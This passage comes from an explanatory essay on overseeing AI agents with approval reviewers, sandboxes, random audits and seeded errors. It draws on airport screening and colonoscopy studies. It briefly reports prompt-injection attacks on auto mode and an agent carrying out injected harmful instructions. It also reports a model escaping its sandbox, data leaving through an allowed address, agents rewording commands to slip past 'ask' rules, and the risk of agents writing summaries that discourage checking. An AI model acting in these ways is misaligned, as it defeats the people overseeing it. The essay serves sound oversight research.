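A reviewer can also miss harm because the command's text doesn't show it. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks around such commands. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, so a reviewer that read only the request and command could not tell the two versions apart.

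They also built a reviewer called Caper, which runs each command in a sealed-off environment before deciding. A model reads a short report of what changed, and the software either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 72% of the time without a reviewer, 63% with auto mode and 8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless twins. A model that predicted the effects instead of observing them prevented slightly more harm but blocked 62% of the twins.

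Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the reviewer, so the 63% does not measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. The comparison between observed and predicted effects is more reliable, because the model stayed the same and only the evidence changed.

This method works for files, which software can restore, but not for emails or payments. For a refund, software can instead calculate the effect on the customer's total before issuing it, as in the coffee machine case.

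### Better approvals or less access

Most people in this debate no longer defend asking users to approve every command, but they disagree about how far to trust automated reviewers instead. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because it can give different answers to the same question. Yang and colleagues found this inconsistency in Claude Code's reviewer, which missed 10, 13 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. Willison prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections.

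In August 2026 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported a way to deceive auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. He and Willison both think an agent that might encounter an attacker should run in a sandbox, away from passwords and keys. By contrast, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with approvals off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

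Anthropic accepts much of Willison's argument. Its *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, argues that checks by a model will always miss something and need hard limits behind them. In one internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions, and Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks whether the user wanted an action is little help when the user typed the instruction, but limits on files and network access would still work. These limits also save people time. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, approval requests fell by 84%.

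Sandboxes fail too. Anthropic describes a case where data left through an internet address that the sandbox was supposed to allow, and Willison has written about an OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox during a security test in July 2026. An agent also needs some dangerous access to be useful. A refund agent, for example, needs access to payments. It makes sense to first remove the access an agent doesn't need, and then use an automated reviewer for what remains.

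High-stakes actions still need human review. Anthropic advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves, and its engineers wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. None of the tests compared an automated reviewer with an attentive person who knew the project. There is good evidence that automated review is better than inattentive approval, but that does not justify removing a careful human reviewer from decisions such as deleting a database.

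Claude Code users can require a person for such actions with an "ask" rule. But the rule matches the text of a command, so an agent may get past it by writing the command differently. Keeping the live system's password out of the agent's reach, as in *Guarded Commits*, is safer.

### Whether people review better when they see fewer cases

In OpenAI's snapshot, the user decides on three of every 10,000 actions. A person would probably make three decisions more carefully than 720, because they would be less tired and bad actions would be more common among the ones they see. People miss a smaller share of things that are more common. At Anthropic's March error rates, if one action in 1,000 were overeager, the reviewer would block about 8 bad actions and 40 good ones in every 10,000, so about one in six blocked actions would be bad.

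But the person may have been doing something else for hours when the request arrives. They then have to work out what the agent was doing, a difficulty Bainbridge described for operators who take over during a fault. They may also assume that a request that has passed through an automated system is probably safe.

There is little evidence on how the number of requests affects human reviewers. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of requests. In Yan's experiment, which comes closest to a direct test, automated screening did not improve detection, but even the full set of requests was probably too small to tire anyone.

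Asking a person about blocked actions can even make a system less safe. If the automated reviewer blocks 83% of bad actions and every block stands, 17% of them run. If each blocked action then goes to a person who stops 60% of the bad ones, the total rises to 50%:

17% + (83% × 40%) = 50%.

If every blocked action went to a person, they would mostly be approving good actions that the reviewer had wrongly blocked. It is therefore better for the agent to look for another way first and ask the person only if the task can't continue without the blocked action. The request should include the reason for the block so the person knows what to check.

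People never see the 17% that the automated reviewer allows, so they can't stop them, however carefully they review the cases that do reach them. The company has to send some actions to human review by rule, whether or not the automated reviewer flags them.

An experiment could show whether people review better when they see fewer cases. Researchers would randomly assign developers to see either every request or only a small share of them, and over several weeks would plant the same harmless imitation of a bad command in both groups' requests. A third group would see as few requests as the second but a higher proportion of bad ones, to separate the effect of having fewer requests to review from the effect of bad requests being rare.

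## Checking and adjusting the boundary in operation

Reviewers usually don't learn about bad actions that were never sent to them. To find out whether its boundary works after launch, a company must therefore examine both the actions that ran automatically and those that went to a person.

### Auditing the actions that ran automatically

If the agent starts confidently approving $150 refunds to a new kind of fraudster, the supervisor's queue will look the same as before. Complaints won't reveal the problem either, because people who receive too much money rarely complain. The company therefore has to check some of the automatic refunds itself.

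The refunds to check should be chosen at random. Checking only those with the lowest confidence scores would find more errors per hour, but it would miss errors the agent made with high confidence and would not give an overall error rate.

Suppose staff check 50 automatic refunds a day for 30 days and find no errors in 1,500. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.2%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.2%. That is well under the 0.83% threshold calculated earlier, so it supports letting these refunds run automatically, although the agent may still make some mistakes.

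The calculation assumes the auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only 60%, the upper limit rises to 0.33%. They should work out what the company owed before they see what the agent paid. Some errors take time to appear, such as a returned box that turns out to be empty, so staff should recheck the sample a few weeks later.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for research work that AI produces. A company would take a random sample of outputs and note whether a person reviewed each one, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defects were and when someone found them. This kind of record helps show whether a bad refund went through because a reviewer approved it or because the boundary let it run without review.

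### Measuring the detection rate with seeded errors

The company can measure how many bad requests the supervisor stops by planting test requests in the queue. Staff base these on real past mistakes, with the names and amounts changed. The harness keeps a hidden list of the test requests and blocks payment if the supervisor approves one. It then shows the supervisor that the request was a test and what was wrong with it.

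Suppose the company plants two errors a day for 20 working days, and the supervisor stops 24 of the 40. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. With the costs used earlier, the threshold would be 1.1% at a detection rate of 45% and 0.68% at 74%. None of the three groups of refunds in the earlier example has an error rate between those two thresholds, so a more precise measurement would not change which groups the supervisor reviews.

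Forty tests are too few to detect small changes. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 50%, the company would need nearly 400 tests before the change and as many after it.

Planting errors in the review queue tests only the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across all of an agent's activity and counting those that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. It reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so a test limited to the reviewers' queue would miss nearly all of it. The refund company could insert 100 bad proposals before the boundary. If the harness escalates 80 of them and the supervisor stops 48 of those, 52 would have gone out, 20 because the harness did not escalate them and 32 because the supervisor did not stop them.

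A supervisor who refused every request would score 100% on seeded errors, so the company also needs a second person to re-examine some of the refusals and count the refunds that should have been approved.

### Evidence from airport screening

Airports have long used seeded errors in baggage screening. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in baggage, so many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of dangerous items into the images of roughly 1% to 4% of bags. When screeners press a button to report something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether the item was a test.

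*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the inserted images also tended to catch more of the real items, so the scores reflect a useful skill. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the inserted images. A company should likewise expect its supervisor to miss a larger share of real errors than of seeded ones.

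One reason may be that some test images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays and 8% of images of bags. Seeded refunds could have similar flaws, such as an order number in the wrong format.

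Familiarity can also raise scores. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught more of the inserted images as the years passed. They may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only a small share of them each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

Airports also hope that the tests keep screeners alert by making threats less rare, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was adding short periods when targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, and it also caused more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, screeners did not find more cancers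 when test cases were added than when the images were screened twice. Seeding errors is therefore better justified for measuring review than for improving it.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep running covert tests, which also cover bag searches and other parts of the checkpoint. The refund company could do the same by having an employee pose as a customer and try to get a refund they aren't owed. This would test the agent, the boundary and the supervisor together.

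### Testing staff fairly

Mitchell and colleagues recommend seeded errors but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer may later use the results for other purposes. People may also start working towards the score. A supervisor whose bonus depends on catching seeded errors could refuse anything unusual, or learn to recognise the tests and pay less attention to real requests.

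Individual scores also depend heavily on luck. If two equally good supervisors each faced 40 seeded errors, their scores would differ by ten points or more over a third of the time. When a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend that at least 80% of the variation between people's scores reflect real differences, and ideally over 90%. They calculated that airport screeners needed an average of 214 tests each to reach 80% and 481 to reach 90%. At two tests a day, a refund supervisor would need about five months to reach 80%, assuming that supervisors differ as much as screeners do.

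Many airports nevertheless act on these scores. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass an examination before resuming work, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their results.

The refund company should tell its supervisors that it uses seeded errors, let them see and challenge their results, and state in writing how it will use those results. Each test should include the facts needed to catch the error, since otherwise a miss reflects what the screen left out rather than how well the supervisor reviewed the case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or training. The company would find it hard to justify disciplining a supervisor on the basis of 40 tests.

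### Other measures and how they mislead

A company can collect most other measures at no extra cost from its logs. Each of them can improve while the review gets worse.

| Measure | Apparent good news | Another explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | It falls because the agent is surer of its work | The agent has become overconfident, or a new fraud looks routine | Audit automatic refunds |
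| Approval rate | It rises because the agent proposes fewer bad refunds | The supervisor has stopped reading | Plant seeded errors |
| Decision time | It falls because the supervisor has become more skilled | The supervisor is skimming | Plant seeded errors in simple and complicated requests |
| Reversals | Staff reverse few refunds because few were wrong | Nobody checks, and overpaid customers stay silent | Audit automatic and approved refunds |
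| Waiting time | It falls because there are enough supervisors | They are rushing, or requests are expiring unanswered | Count expired requests and look at the longest waits |

A high approval rate can sometimes show that review is bad, though not that it is good. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often people overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong, and argues that someone who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. In the refund supervisor's queue, about 5.6 of every 100 requests are bad. If the supervisor refuses only one in 100, the detection rate is at most 18%, even if every refusal is right.

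Several measures together are more informative than one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for decisions that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, complicated requests that take no longer to review than simple ones, and reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns are reasons to add more seeded errors, but they don't prove that anyone has become careless, since an experienced reviewer may also need less time.

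### Widening or narrowing the boundary

The company should decide on changes for one type of action at a time. A good record on damaged goods is little evidence about stolen accounts. Before letting more actions of a given type run automatically, the owner of the rule should be able to show that:

- in a random sample checked by someone other than the original reviewer, the upper limit on the error rate is below the threshold for that type;
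- the harness limits each action and the daily total;
- the audits would reveal a rise in errors, and staff have practised stopping the agent and correcting its mistakes.

Suppose the company is considering automatic refunds of $200 to $300, and a bad one would cost $600. With a $2 review and a detection rate of 60%, the threshold is an error rate of 0.56%. The company would need about 540 checked refunds with no errors to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, or about 850 if it found one error. It should fix the sample size beforehand, because staff who keep checking and stop as soon as the result looks good will widen the boundary too often.

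Narrowing the boundary should take less evidence, because a few days of unnecessary review usually cost less than a few days of undetected fraud. The company can set a trigger in advance. If staff audit 250 refunds a week and the true error rate is 0.2%, they would find three or more errors by chance about once every 70 weeks. If the error rate rose to 2%, they would find that many in 88% of weeks. Three errors in a week is therefore a reasonable trigger for suspending automatic refunds of the affected type. A single payment that the harness should have blocked, such as one above the limit, is also enough reason to suspend them.

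Sending all the suspended refunds to the supervisor could overload the queue and lower the detection rate for everything in it. The harness can instead hold the refunds for a day while staff look for the cause.

### Retesting after a change

Zhu and Cai argue that an agent's results are specific to its combination of model, harness, surroundings and the person or organisation that gives it authority. They cite a study of coding agents in which redesigning the commands available to an agent materially changed its performance. By this reasoning, 1,500 error-free audits are weak evidence of how the refund agent will perform after its model changes.

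| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Its confidence scores mean something different, or it finds new ways to do a task | Calibration, the ranking of refunds, and the error rate among automatic ones |
| A new tool or permission | The agent can combine steps in ways nobody sorted | The list of actions, the limits in software, and attempts to get round them |
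| A new type of case, such as a new product line | Past cases no longer resemble current ones | The error rate for that type, with human review until there is enough evidence |
| A new review screen or reviewer | The old detection rate no longer applies | Seeded errors and wrongful refusals |

The company can first test a new model on saved cases with known answers. The new model can then propose refunds alongside the old one for a week or two without paying any, so that staff can examine the cases where the two disagree. For the first few weeks after the switch, the company should audit more refunds than usual. A vendor may update a model without much notice, so the harness should request a fixed version where the vendor offers one and record the version with every action.

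### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A detection rate can also fall because the reviewer has lost practice, even when neither the agent nor the screen has changed. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths and used it on some days but not others.

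The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

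The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them could have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with and without AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The centres may also have reorganised their work. Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

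In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who have AI may simply move their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In a reply published alongside the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

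Later studies did not find the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not fall, and it improved among doctors who were good at it at the start. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. The researchers wrote in their *Reply to Henry and East* that the studies so far differ too much in length, participants and methods to settle the matter.

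Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after, but this rise almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

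Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would not help the refund company, whose supervisor works with the agent every day.

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues made the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, its supervisor gets less practice finding and weighing evidence, becomes worse at both, and approves more bad actions. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking. This risk is a reason not to treat approvals as proof of good work when training a model.

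The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It includes developers' complaints about the difficulty of staying attentive and a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that people get worse at catching an agent's mistakes over months of review. Review may build skill when people learn the results. The programmers who searched for silent defects fixed more of them after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed, though only within a single session.

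### Keeping reviewers in practice

The most common proposal is regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off and to measure doctors' performance both with and without it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends testing how many seeded faults reviewers catch unaided. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks.

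None of these studies tested whether such a programme preserves the ability to supervise an agent. The Norwegian trial is consistent with the idea that time without AI restores performance, but all its doctors stopped using AI altogether, so it can't show whether an afternoon a week would be enough. A company with many supervisors could find out by giving a randomly chosen half weekly practice and comparing the two groups' detection rates after six months.

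The refund company can build some of this practice into the audits it already needs. When the supervisor audits some of the automatic refunds, they can work out what the company owed before seeing what the agent paid. This gives them regular practice deciding ordinary cases without help and keeps them familiar with normal refunds, which otherwise never reach their queue.
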